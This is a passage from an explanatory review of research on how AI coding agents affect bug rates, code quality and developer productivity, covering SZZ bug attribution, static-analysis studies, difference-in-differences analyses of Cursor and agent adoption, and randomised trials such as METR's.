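A search for the word "fix" creates other errors. It would match the "fix:" commit that only restyled Devin's PHP code, and SZZ could then label Devin's original commit as bug-inducing because of its formatting. The restyling could also cause the opposite error if one of those lines contains a real bug, because git blame may attribute the line to the person who restyled it instead of to Devin.

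Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues (2021) measured SZZ's errors in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle*, using fixes in which developers had named the commit that caused the bug. On these fixes, the version of SZZ in PyDriller, a popular tool for mining repositories, had a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.67, meaning that about six in ten of the commits it flagged were wrong and it missed a third of the right ones.

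### Do agents introduce more bugs?

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) used PyDriller's version in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* to compare 2,275 merged agent pull requests with 2,275 merged human ones, all from Python repositories with more than 100 stars. They divided the time between each repository's first and last agent pull request into four equal periods and sampled the same number of agent and human pull requests from each period.

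In every quarter, bug-inducing commits appeared in a smaller share of agent pull requests than human ones. The difference was statistically significant only in the last quarter (p = 0.021), and even then it was negligible. That result is weak evidence because a standard correction for four tests would require a p-value below 0.0125.

This result is in the opposite direction from the follow-up study's. The two groups are well matched because they come from the same projects and periods, and the search for fixes doesn't appear to depend on AIDev's small human sample. But the researchers identified fixes by keyword, and most of the commits PyDriller flags may be false positives. If those errors affect both groups equally, they would hide part of any real difference.

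The agents' bug-inducing share also fell significantly between the second and third quarters. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest that better models or more experienced reviewers may explain the fall. People have also had less time to find bugs in newer code, which would produce the same pattern.

Khosravani and Mockus used a simpler method on a much larger collection. For each human bug fix, they checked whether an agent had made the previous commit to the same file, then compared how often this happened with the agent's share of all commits in the project. Commits by Claude Code, OpenHands and Aider all preceded human bug fixes less often than expected from each agent's share of commits.

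They checked this shortcut against line-level SZZ on 357 pairs of fixes and files. In 99% of cases, the two methods agreed on whether an agent or a person was responsible. But the shortcut attributed only 2.0% of the cases, about seven, to agents, so labeling every case "human" would have matched line-level SZZ about as often. The comparison also leaves out bugs that agents fixed, and agents often repair their own work, so it probably makes agent-written code look better than it is.

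*SZZBench* (Higo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in testing SZZ tools. It uses 279 small, generated Git histories in which the right answer is known. It also compares each tool with 26 naive rules, such as always choosing the second commit, because a high score means little if one of those rules does just as well.

### What static analysis finds in single changes

Static-analysis tools can find possible faults before anyone reports a bug. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) is the largest static-analysis study of AI code. It covers 302,579 commits that credit Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin, from 6,299 repositories with at least 100 stars.

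The researchers ran three tools on the Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files in each commit, as they stood before and after the commit. They counted a warning as new if it appeared only afterwards, on a line the commit had changed. They left out tests, configuration files and copied libraries.

AI commits introduced 484,366 warnings. Of these, 89.3% were code smells, such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily break it. Another 6.0% concerned correctness and 4.7% security. In one of the more serious cases, Devin added a reference to an undefined variable in the web-scraping tool Firecrawl, and the program crashed whenever that code ran. A maintainer fixed it 42 days later.

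Only 9.1% of AI commits introduced any warnings, but those that did introduced an average of 17.5 each. The ranking of the assistants therefore depends on what researchers count. Gemini had the highest share of commits with a new warning (14.8%), while Claude had the most new warnings per commit (1.95).

Two people checked 99 of the warnings and judged 85.9% to be real issues. About 22.7% of the warnings the researchers tracked were still present in the latest version of the code. The others may not all have been fixed deliberately, since a warning also disappears when someone deletes the file.

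AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they introduced (439,817 against 432,748), but they introduced more correctness and security warnings than they removed. The small net drop in code smells could come from how the researchers counted them. They counted a warning as new only if it was on a changed line, but counted an old one as fixed whenever they could no longer match it in the file.

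The study has no human baseline, so its figures, including the 9.1%, can't show whether AI code is worse than human code. Liu and colleagues left out a baseline because hidden AI use would make it unreliable, which is a fair concern. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) uses a similar before-and-after design on 1,210 merged agent pull requests and also compares agents with each other.

Studies that do include people find small or inconsistent differences:

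- *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* compares 2,645 matched pairs of agent and human pull requests. Agents introduced a smell in 10.4% of theirs and people in 10.3%. The task and the repository mattered more than who had written the change.
- *Testing with Coding Agents* finds that agent-supported pull requests added fewer smells than human ones when they created new tests, but more when they modified existing tests. At the level of individual tests, there was no significant overall difference.
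- Kraishan found security smells in 2.9% of agent pull requests, which was below the human rate. Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, about twice the human one. Its pull requests are also much larger, which gives each one more chances to contain a smell.

Baumann and colleagues found a larger gap in SWE-chat, where vibe-coded commits had the most security warnings per line, but they didn't compare similar tasks.

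### What security advisories can show

A published vulnerability is stronger evidence of a fault than a warning is. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* lists vulnerabilities that its researchers have traced to AI-written code. By 24 March 2026, it had scanned 46,831 advisories and linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI, including 43 rated high or critical.

Vibe Security Radar starts with the commit that fixed a vulnerability and uses SZZ-style tracing to find the commits that may have introduced it. It then searches those commits for the signatures of 40 AI tools. A language model checks each match and filters out those that didn't cause the flaw, which should remove many of SZZ's false matches.

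The share of vulnerabilities caused by AI can't be calculated by dividing 78 by 46,831 (0.17%), because only 24% of the advisories had a fix to trace and many flaws may be in code older than today's agents. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, told The Register (*Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*) that an earlier count of 74 was a lower bound, not a ratio. Zhao gave the example of OpenClaw, which has more than 300 advisories and appears to be largely vibe-coded. The team could confirm only about 20 cases there because most of the AI traces are gone.

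Even a complete count wouldn't show whether agent code is riskier. Researchers would also need to know how much agent code is in use, how long it has been there and how closely people have examined it.

Advisories can also show agents repairing security flaws. Segal and colleagues linked 469 advisories to agents, 249 of them with high or critical severity. The linked commits are repairs, so counting them as faults that agents caused would reverse the result.

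Developers sometimes say directly that AI caused a problem. In *AI-Generated Code Issues*, Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) searched commit messages from January 2022 to October 2025 for statements such as "fix syntax errors caused by me trusting Copilot". They read all 914 matches to remove false ones, such as fixes for problems that Copilot had reported. With evidence from 299 conversations and 20 interviews, they identified 87 types of problem. These types are useful for deciding what to check in AI-written code, but they can't give a fault rate, because many developers don't say what caused a bug and few would write that a bug came from a human.

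### The same fault rates can produce different totals

Agents and people may also do different kinds of work. Suppose documentation changes need a fix 2% of the time and new features need one 20% of the time, whoever writes them. Suppose also that agents mostly write documentation and people mostly write features.

| | Documentation | Features | Changes that need a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 80% of changes | 20% of changes | 0.80 × 2% + 0.20 × 20% = 5.6% |
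| People | 20% of changes | 80% of changes | 0.20 × 2% + 0.80 × 20% = 16.4% |

People's changes seem to need almost three times as many fixes as agents' changes, although both groups are equally reliable at each type of task. Comparing documentation with documentation and features with features would remove the difference, as would calculating both totals for the same mix of work. If each group's work were half documentation and half features, 11% of its changes would need fixes.

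In AIDev, new features make up 43.0% of agent pull requests and 29.4% of human ones, which could make agents look less reliable than they are. Suppose features needed fixes 20% of the time and all other work 2%, whoever wrote the code. The overall rate would then be 9.7% for agents and 7.3% for people, about a third higher for agents even though they were just as reliable on each type of task. *Who Finishes the Job?* doesn't control for the type of task, so this could explain some of the difference it reports.

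### Faults that nobody has found

Most of these measures include only faults that someone has noticed. If agents and people both make faulty changes 10% of the time, but users find 30% of the agents' faults and 60% of the people's, the measured rates will be 3% and 6%. Users could find a smaller share of agents' faults if agents often work on rarely used features, or a larger share if agents work on the most heavily used parts of a program.

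Thirty days is also a short time to wait for a fault to appear. A mistake in Ana's leap-year code could go unnoticed until the next 29 February, up to four years later.

Later commits changed few of the lines in Devin's huge pull request to the PDF library pdfme, but *Vibe Security Radar* has since linked Devin to a pdfme vulnerability that lets a malicious file exhaust a computer's memory. The flaw may come from a different Devin change. Either way, a study of how long code goes unchanged would have counted the faulty lines as durable until someone repaired them.

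### Unequal scrutiny and difficult tasks

Stricter review before a merge can make agents' merged code look more reliable than their work as a whole. This may happen with security changes, since *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) finds that projects merged 61.5% of agents' security-related pull requests, 17.7 percentage points below the rate for people's. After a merge, maintainers who distrust agents may look harder for faults in agents' code, which would make it look less reliable.

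The relationship between review and later fixes depends on whether pull requests are compared across all projects or within one repository. *Who Finishes the Job?* finds that across all projects, agent pull requests with a verified fix had received slightly less review than the others. Within the same repository, a pull request with ten times as many review items had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix, probably because reviewers comment more on changes that are already difficult or troubled.

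Difficulty may also explain the study's strongest association, which is between commits and fixes. Within a repository, an agent pull request with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix, after accounting for the number of files. But researchers can't simply use commits to adjust for difficulty when they compare agents with people. If an agent needs ten attempts at a task that a person would finish in one, the extra commits are partly a result of the agent's weakness, and adjusting for them would hide that weakness.

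Labels such as "feature" don't solve this problem, because one feature may take minutes and another may take weeks. Developers can give an agent the easy features and keep the hard ones, or give it jobs they find too tedious to check carefully. A project normally merges only one solution to each problem, so its history doesn't show how the other kind of author would have done on the same task.

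## Does adopting agents change a project's speed and quality?

Projects that began using coding agents in 2024 and 2025 usually added much more code in the first month. How long the increase lasted varies by study and type of project. The same studies report more static-analysis warnings and more complex code after adoption, but that result is less certain because it changes with the statistical method.

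These studies compare whole projects instead of individual changes, so researchers don't need to know which lines an agent wrote. They can also detect effects that don't appear in any single pull request. For example, if Ana spends so much time reviewing agents' work that she writes less code herself, her project's monthly totals will include both the extra reviews and the drop in her own code.

### Why a before-and-after comparison fails

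Khosravani and Mockus found that commits rose 6.82-fold after projects adopted OpenHands, an open-source agent. They rightly call the comparison descriptive, because most projects that use OpenHands had an agent almost from the start, so there is often little earlier activity to compare with. Suppose Ana creates a repository, makes five commits in the first month and then adds an agent. If she writes most of the program in the second month and makes 34 commits, her activity has risen 6.8-fold, but much of that growth would have happened without the agent.

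*From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) accounts for growth by estimating each project's trend before adoption and testing whether it changes afterwards. If a project was already making ten more commits each month than the month before, later commits are compared with a continuation of that trend. But this method cannot separate the agent's effect from the effects of anything else that happened at the same time, such as a new sponsor or a surge in users.

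### What difference-in-differences assumes

Difference-in-differences, the method Awan used to study reviews, also subtracts the change in similar projects without agents. Suppose adopters go from 100 commits a month to 180, while the control projects go from 100 to 130. The estimated effect is

(180 − 100) − (130 − 100) = 50 commits a month.

The method assumes that adopters would have reached 130 commits without agents. The extra 50 commits are therefore a 38% increase over the expected number, and most of these studies report their results as this kind of percentage.

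This calculation depends on the parallel-trends assumption that, without agents, adopters would on average have changed as much as the controls did. The two groups can start at different levels.

A planned release can easily break this assumption. Suppose the adopters were all preparing a major new version and started using agents to help with it. Their developers would have worked more in those months anyway, making 170 commits without agents. The true effect is then 10 commits, but the calculation still gives 50 because the controls had no release to prepare.

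Nobody can observe what adopters would have done without agents, so researchers check whether adopters and comparison projects had similar trends before adoption. This can show whether adopters were already growing faster, but it can't detect the effect of extra work for a release that began in the same month the project started using an agent.

### What happened when projects adopted Cursor

He, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, used this method to study Cursor. They searched GitHub for Cursor's configuration files and treated the first commit to touch one as the adoption date. Removing repositories with fewer than ten stars left 806 adopters, half of which had three or fewer contributors. The projects adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, and the monthly data continue until August 2025.

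To find controls, the researchers built a model that used each project's age and earlier activity, including monthly changes over the previous six months, to estimate its probability of adopting Cursor. They matched each adopter with three projects that never adopted Cursor but had a similar estimated probability and the same main programming language. Several adopters could share a control, so the matching produced 1,380 controls. Even after matching, adopters had averaged about 10,100 recorded GitHub events before adoption, compared with about 2,400 for controls, although this gap was modest relative to the huge variation among projects.

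Because projects adopted Cursor in different months, a simple version of the method can end up using earlier adopters as controls for later ones. The researchers avoided this in two steps:

1. They used only the months without Cursor to model the expected outcome for any project and month. The model combines the project's usual level, changes that affect all projects in that month, and characteristics such as its age, contributors and lines of code.
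2. They predicted the outcome for each adopter in each month after adoption, and subtracted the prediction from what happened.

In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines as expected and made 55% more commits. In the second month, they made 14.5% more commits. After that, neither measure was significantly above the expected level. Averaged over all the months after adoption, lines added were up 28.6%, and commits were up 2.6%, which was not statistically significant.

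The quality measures didn't return to their earlier levels. Static-analysis warnings averaged 30% above the expected number, and code complexity averaged 41% above its expected level. Duplicated code didn't change significantly.

### Why did the extra speed disappear?

One explanation is that the additional code slowed later work. To test this, He and colleagues used a second model to estimate how warnings and complexity in one month affect the lines added in the next. More complex projects did add less code later. But by the model's estimates, a 41% rise in complexity would reduce lines added by only about 22%, far too little to cancel the initial jump. The researchers also doubt that this is the whole explanation.

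The study suggests that many developers tried Cursor with enthusiasm, became frustrated and stopped. Configuration files can't show whether anyone kept using the tool, so the study estimates the average effect of visibly adopting Cursor, including in projects that soon abandoned it. The effect of using it steadily could be larger.

To check this, the researchers looked separately at months in which someone edited the Cursor files, and found that the speed gain lasted in those months. This support is weaker than it seems, because any month with an edit has at least one commit, so the check selects months when people were working on the project.

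A better check included only the adopting projects where the people who edited Cursor's files had made at least 80% of all commits. In these projects, the speed gain was still temporary, but warnings and complexity rose more than in the full sample. If Cursor causes the increase, it should be larger where Cursor users write most of the code, so the result supports a causal interpretation. It doesn't rule out a planned release as the explanation, since a release could also have a larger effect in a project with one dominant developer.

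The main pattern was weaker but still held when the researchers kept only months with at least ten commits, so inactive projects don't explain the whole result. Other visible AI use doesn't either, since the results were similar in the 419 adopters with no sign of another AI tool.

### The quality result depends on the method

An appendix to the study repeats the analysis with two other versions of difference-in-differences. The table gives the average change after adoption.

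| Outcome | Main method | Two-way fixed effects | Callaway–Sant'Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% (not significant) | +17.8% | −0.7% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +28.6% | +82.7% | +53.6% |
| Warnings | +30.3% | +18.5% | −10.5% (not significant) |
| Complexity | +41.6% | +26.0% | −3.8% (not significant) |

All three methods show that adopters added more code, but they give different estimates of how much and different results for quality. Two-way fixed effects, an older method, can be biased when projects adopt at different times, so it provides only weak support for the main result. The Callaway–Sant'Anna method avoids that bias and shows no significant increase in warnings or complexity.

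He and colleagues point out that this method estimates the effect separately for each month's adopters, and many of those groups have fewer than 100 projects. That makes the estimates imprecise, but it doesn't fully explain why they differ from the main result. The 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors, run from about −30% to +14% for warnings and from −23% to +20% for complexity, and neither includes the main result.

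Callaway–Sant'Anna adjusts only for what projects were like before adoption, while the other two methods also adjust for later changes, including growth in the code. Adjusting for later changes can remove the influence of unrelated events, but it can also distort the estimate because agents themselves affect the size of the code. Statisticians don't agree on which approach is better here, and the researchers advise caution about the quality findings. The increase in code is therefore much better established than the decline in quality.

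### More warnings, or just more code?

A larger program usually has more warnings, even if its code is no worse. If a project grows from 10,000 lines with 100 warnings to 13,000 lines with 130, the total rises by 30%, but there are still ten warnings per 1,000 lines.

This may be what happened with Cursor. When He and colleagues used their month-by-month model to compare projects with similar code size and growth, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings. They conclude that Cursor may cause no more problems than equally fast growth would cause in any project. Complexity was still 9% higher, which suggests that the code was somewhat harder to follow.

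This explanation is incomplete, though, because the difference-in-differences model already adjusts for lines of code, so its 30% should be an increase beyond what a project's size would predict. The two models handle size and timing differently, and the study doesn't fully explain why they disagree.

Other researchers measure density directly. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026), a difference-in-differences study of Java projects, uses architectural smells (signs of poor overall structure) per 1,000 lines as its main outcome. Density can mislead in the opposite way, because it can fall while the total rises. If the project with 100 warnings grew to 20,000 lines with 150 warnings, its density would fall from 10 to 7.5 per 1,000 lines, but its maintainers would have 50 more warnings to deal with. Density better measures how well someone writes code, but the total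 is more useful for estimating how much work the code may cause.

### Agents that open pull requests

Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, repeated the Cursor analysis for agents that open pull requests, such as Codex, Devin and Claude Code. They extended the AIDev data to November 2025 and dated each project's adoption from its first agent pull request.

The table shows the average change in two groups of adopters. "Agent-first" projects had no configuration files for Copilot, Cursor or Windsurf, while "IDE-first" projects had such files before their first agent pull request. (An IDE is a program in which developers write and test code.)

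| Outcome | Agent-first (401 projects) | IDE-first (117 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36.3% | +3.1% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +76.6% | −6.3% (not significant) |
| Warnings | +17.7% | +19.0% (not significant) |
| Complexity | +34.9% | +42.9% |

The study reports about 18% more warnings and 39% more complexity overall. These figures seem to be simple averages of the two groups' results, so the 117 IDE-first projects together count as much as the 401 others.

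Only agent-first projects became much faster. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that IDE-first projects had already gained most of what AI could offer. But the IDE-first projects were also more popular, with a median of 423 stars against 68 for agent-first projects. A large project may be unable to merge code much faster, whatever tools it used before, because its maintainers have to review everything.

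The speed gain in agent-first projects also lasted much longer than the gain in projects that adopted Cursor. Six months after adoption, agent-first projects were still adding at least roughly 50% more lines of code than expected. Part of this difference probably arises because the researchers included an adopter only if it had at least ten agent pull requests. This rule excluded a project that tried an agent twice and then became inactive, but a control project that became inactive could stay in. The Cursor study had no such rule, so its average includes projects that tried Cursor and gave up.

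The controls are weaker in this study too. The model that predicted adoption separated adopters from other projects almost perfectly (AUC of 0.92 to 0.99), which means that few other projects resembled the adopters closely enough to be good matches. The researchers found only 73 controls for the 117 IDE-first projects.

Complexity in the IDE-first projects was already significantly higher than expected two months before their first agent pull request. The agents can't have caused that, unless developers were already using them in ways that left no pull request. Agarwal and colleagues don't see a sustained difference in trends before adoption but call these early differences concerning. Their study adds newer data and more agents to the evidence that complexity rises, but it isn't independent of the Cursor study, because the two teams share members and used the same main method.

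### Do instruction files protect a project's code?

Giving agents written rules may help limit increases in complexity and warnings. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares the same adopters with and without AI configuration files, which ranged from simple coding rules to instructions for several agents working together. Among agent-first projects, complexity rose by 53% in those without the files and 27% in those with them, while warnings rose by 24% and 14%, respectively.

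The difference between the two groups is large, but it could be due to chance. Treating their estimates as independent gives a p-value of about 0.18 for the gap in complexity and 0.40 for the gap in warnings. This calculation is rough because the groups share controls. Still, a significant increase in each group doesn't show that one increase was larger.

Configuration could reduce complexity directly. If Ana uses an instruction file to tell the agent to reuse her existing date functions, the agent may not write a second set. But a team that writes such a file may also review code more carefully, which would keep its code simpler even without the file. Projects with configuration were also more popular, with a median of 174 stars, compared with 55 for those without.

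The order of events is also unclear. The researchers recorded which projects had configuration files in November 2025, at the end of the study, so some projects may have added them months after adopting an agent. A team whose agents were working well might have written better instructions for them, in which case the files would be a result of the good outcome.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues considered the late date acceptable because most teams leave their configuration files alone. In their sample of private company repositories, 73.8% of these files never changed after the first commit. Open-source projects seem to change theirs more often. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) finds that 80.0% of AGENTS.md files and 67.7% of CLAUDE.md files have more than one commit. Even a file that never changes can be new, so the researchers would need to know when each project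 first added one.

An instruction file is also not always a sign of care, since an agent can write one in a minute. About a third of the open-source instruction sets show traces of a generator, a tool or another project, or first appeared in a commit marked as AI-assisted.

The groups may also use different agents. By definition, agent-first projects have no configuration files for Copilot, Cursor or Windsurf, so the files in the configured group must mostly belong to other tools, such as Claude Code. The comparison could therefore partly reflect which agent a project used.

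The Cursor study also gives reason to doubt that configuration files help. The researchers identified adopters by their Cursor configuration files, so every adopter had one, yet the study's main method still estimated a 41% rise in complexity. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues describe their findings as a source of hypotheses, which seems right. Researchers could test whether the files help by giving them to a random half of a group of projects that already use the same agent.

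### ArtCraft: half a million lines in six weeks

ArtCraft is a set of open-source apps that imitate commercial programs such as Adobe's Creative Suite and Microsoft Office. A small team started it with coding agents in autumn 2026. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counts 11,760 commits and 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days.

Rupture Brief Tech's *Coding Agents Wrote ArtCraft's First Code Before Outsiders Took Over* (2026) reports on a study by Dominik Sobania and Martin Briesch, which covered the first 13 apps up to 13 November. Within six weeks, the seven apps in the first wave averaged about half a million lines and 300 commit authors. The researchers compared them with the ten most-starred GitHub projects from each year between 2014 and 2020. Those 70 projects took about three years to reach 300 authors.

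This one case is enough to show that a small team with agents can start a program of this size in weeks and attract hundreds of contributors. No one would have expected that from the averages from 2025.

Comparing ArtCraft with older projects doesn't show what agents would do for a typical project, or how much of ArtCraft's growth they caused. Researchers chose ArtCraft because it was extraordinary. The apps also had unusual publicity, and free replacements for Adobe's programs might have attracted many contributors in any year. The older projects are a poor guide to what would have happened without agents, since they had different purposes and started when GitHub had fewer users.

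The volume of code is also a poor guide to whether the apps work. According to InfoQ's *Developer behind the AI-Built Adobe Clones* (2026), the developer said on the forum Hacker News that the project was "not anywhere close to ready". According to the project's own roadmap, it was 45% ready for real work and needed an estimated 2,300 to 4,100 more hours of agents' time to match Adobe's programs.

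Sobania and Briesch also found that 30% to 40% of ArtCraft's commits and pull requests were bug fixes. This share isn't unusual, since Khosravani and Mockus found 41.8% for human commits in projects that use Claude Code, though the two studies may have identified fixes differently. Rupture Brief Tech takes ArtCraft's figure as a sign that repair is becoming about a third of the work in projects that agents start, but the figure gives no reason to think that ArtCraft's code needed more repair than other young projects' code.

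### What do these measures measure?

The number of commits depends partly on how people divide their work and whether they squash their commits. If a project starts squashing pull requests when it adopts an agent, its commit count can fall and make it seem slower, even when more work is getting done.

Lines of code used to be a rough measure of effort because someone had to type most of them. The Cursor study justifies using commits and lines of code by citing research in which these measures agreed fairly well with team leaders' views of productivity. That research predates coding agents, so the relationship may no longer hold.

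*Is This Code Mine?* (2026) gives an extreme example from a course in which students had to deliver 100,000 lines of code. One project reached 137,733 lines, but a script had generated 136,991 of them as stub functions (placeholders that do no real work). The application used only the other 742 lines. Open-source developers rarely have such a target, so they have little reason to pad their code deliberately, but the example shows that a line count can mean very little when extra lines take no effort to produce.

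Warnings reflect quality more directly, but many are about style. He and colleagues categorized a sample of about 195,000 warnings from projects that adopted Cursor. After adoption, new warnings per project per month rose from 12 to 33 for naming, from 1.8 to 3.8 for security, and from 7.6 to 9.7 for logic errors. Warnings about the misuse of other software's functions fell. This is a simple before-and-after comparison of the warnings the researchers still had. It shows which kinds of warning make up the totals, but not whether Cursor caused the changes.

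Both studies measure cognitive complexity, which estimates how hard code is for a person to follow. Each condition or loop adds one point, plus another for every level of nesting around it. Three separate conditions score 3, but three nested one inside another score 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, because a reader has to keep all of them in mind.

The scores for a whole program are added together, so the total rises when a project gains new features, even simple ones. A high score also doesn't mean the program is wrong, and some problems need complex code. Ana's leap-year rule needs more conditions than a list of years would, but it works for every year. He and colleagues add that researchers designed the measure for code that people write, so it may not suit code that agents write and maintain. But the readability of that code still matters as long as people have to review it.

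None of these measures shows whether users got something they needed. A project could finish an important feature with fewer lines than before, or add thousands of lines that nobody uses.

### Do the results apply to current agents?

The exact percentages in these studies probably don't apply to newer agents. The Cursor study covers projects that adopted Cursor by March 2025, some of them before Cursor could work as an agent, and the pull request study ends in November 2025. ArtCraft's developer used Claude Opus 5.5, a much more capable model than any in those studies.

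We have only a little evidence on whether the effects change as tools improve. In the Cursor study, warnings and complexity increased slightly less among projects that adopted Cursor after its agent features arrived. The later study found a smaller rise in warnings than the Cursor study (18% against 30%), but a similar rise in complexity. Better tools might explain the smaller rise in warnings, although the two studies cover different projects and products. Hua makes the same objection to comparisons between agents, which usually mix the effects of the model, the tool and the people who chose it.

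Some of the mechanisms seem likely to last. Agents can still produce code faster than maintainers can review it, and larger programs still take more work to maintain. Better models could introduce fewer problems per line but add so many lines that the total still rises. A study of 2026 adopters would have to measure whether this happens.

Such a study would be harder to interpret than the earlier ones, because many of its control projects would probably use AI too, with or without visible traces.

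## What do trials and company records show that public repositories cannot?

Randomised trials can show whether AI tools changed how long work took, because chance decides when developers may use them. Companies' internal records can show who used an AI tool and sometimes which code it wrote. Public repositories rarely contain any of this information. But trials are small and go out of date quickly, and company records mostly describe software that isn't open source.

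Suppose Ana tosses a coin for each of her 20 open issues to decide whether she may use an agent or must work without AI. She can't save the easy issues for the agent, so the two groups should be about equally difficult on average, and the same person works on both. If she times her work, the difference in average time between the groups estimates how access to AI affected her speed. In an ordinary repository, developers choose when to use AI, and their working times aren't recorded.

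### METR's 2025 trial

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial like this using the AI tools available from February to June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 experienced developers who completed 246 tasks in large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and a task took two hours.

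The developers chose real issues from their own projects and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for it. If they could, they were free to use any tool or none, and they mostly chose the editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported their working time, including time spent on changes after review. The researchers estimated

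change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1.

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted larger reductions than the developers did.

Randomisation balances task difficulty only on average. In this trial, the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, judging by the forecasts that developers made before the coin toss. A simple comparison of average times gives a slowdown of 34%, and adjusting for the forecasts reduces it to 19%. Researchers who mine repositories have no comparable way to adjust for difficulty, because repositories don't contain such forecasts.

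When AI was allowed in the trial, developers wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had forecast a task to take. A study that counted lines would have found a gain, even though the tasks took longer. Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, but spent about 9% of it reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for the AI.

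This is good evidence that early-2025 tools slowed these developers down on these tasks, but we can't infer much from it about beginners, new projects or current agents. Becker and colleagues point out that AI could still greatly speed up work on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

The developers also decided which tasks to submit. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The comparison between submitted tasks is still fair, but AI might have helped more with the tasks they held back.

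### Why the follow-up was harder to interpret

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers working on more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on task time in either group.

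METR considers the data unreliable because more developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Lower pay ($50 an hour, down from $150) probably contributed to the refusals. Between 30% and 50% of participants also said they had withheld some tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

This can hide a large benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI, and AI halves the time for four of them but doesn't help with the other six. Using AI would reduce the total from ten hours to eight, a saving of 20%. If the developer withholds those four tasks, the trial will show no saving.

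*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyzes the data to examine how much missing tasks and developers could have affected the results. The estimated overall speedup rises from 6% to about 20% under deliberately generous assumptions about what was missing. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its raw estimates, but considers the data only very weak evidence of its size.

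Timing each task became difficult because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran. A trial that times one task at a time can also miss the benefit of running several agents at once.

METR (2026) tried a cheaper method, using 5,305 Claude Code session logs from seven of its own staff. A language model estimated how long the work would have taken without AI, and METR compared this with the time staff spent prompting the agent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold, but METR treats them as a rough upper limit on the real gain. In a check of eight pull requests, about half of the work was work that staff wouldn't have done without AI, so the agent didn't save them the full time it would have taken by hand.

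Epoch AI, a research group, adapted this method to public pull requests in OpenAI's Codex repository. Without session logs, it had to estimate working days from commit times, and it had no record of actual working time to check those estimates against.

### What other trials can test

Earlier trials found that AI made developers faster, but on different work. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers built a simple web server in JavaScript, and those with Copilot finished 55.8% faster. Becker and colleagues note that this task is unlike most software development and probably resembles code in the model's training data.

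Larger trials have taken place inside companies. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarises a trial of 4,867 developers at three companies. The trial found an average gain of 26%, measured in pull requests rather than working time, and mostly among junior developers. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) describes a Google trial with 96 engineers. Those with AI completed a set task about 21% faster, although the evidence was weaker after adjusting for other factors.

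A trial can also test whether AI-assisted code is harder to maintain. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), one group of developers added a feature to a program, some with AI and some without. Other developers, who didn't choose which version they received, then extended that code without AI. The study found no systematic difference in how easily they could extend the two kinds of code. This is more direct evidence about maintainability than code survival is, because everyone in the second group had the same task. But one short exercise can't show what happens after years of changes to a large project.

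### Recording who wrote the code as they write it

Google can identify AI-written code without relying on trailers or classifiers, because its development tools label each changed byte as AI-generated or human-typed as people write the code. In *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026) traced these labels to the final lines of code and used them to study 3.52 million changes made between April 2025 and April 2026. If Ana's tools kept such records, the condition she rewrote would count as hers and the rest of the function as the agent's, even after a squash merge.

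Among code with a known origin, the AI-generated share rose from 29% to 69% during the study. The researchers examined C++ in more detail and compared mostly AI-generated changes with mostly human-written ones:

| Outcome | AI-generated relative to human-written |
|---|---|
| Review threads that had to be resolved before submission | 1.92 times |
| Review comments | 1.39 times |
| Time to merge | 1.19 times |
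| Build failures | About 1.3 times |
| Reverts | About 0.9 times |

These figures don't show that AI caused the extra review work, because they don't adjust for the size of the change. The median AI-generated change was 2.7 times as long as the median human one (89 lines against 33). AI-generated changes had only 1.39 times as many comments, so they may have had fewer comments per line.

The study also tracked code in use, which is rarely possible with a public repository. Over the year, the computing cost of functions written mostly by AI rose 31%, compared with 25% for functions written mostly by humans. Unnecessary copying and memory allocation may explain the difference, since static analysis warnings about them were 39% more common in AI-generated code.

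Accurate labels solve the attribution problem, but developers still choose when to use AI. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the AI share may vary with task difficulty, the author's experience and reviewers' habits. The labels also don't separate simple completions from agents' work, or older models from newer ones.

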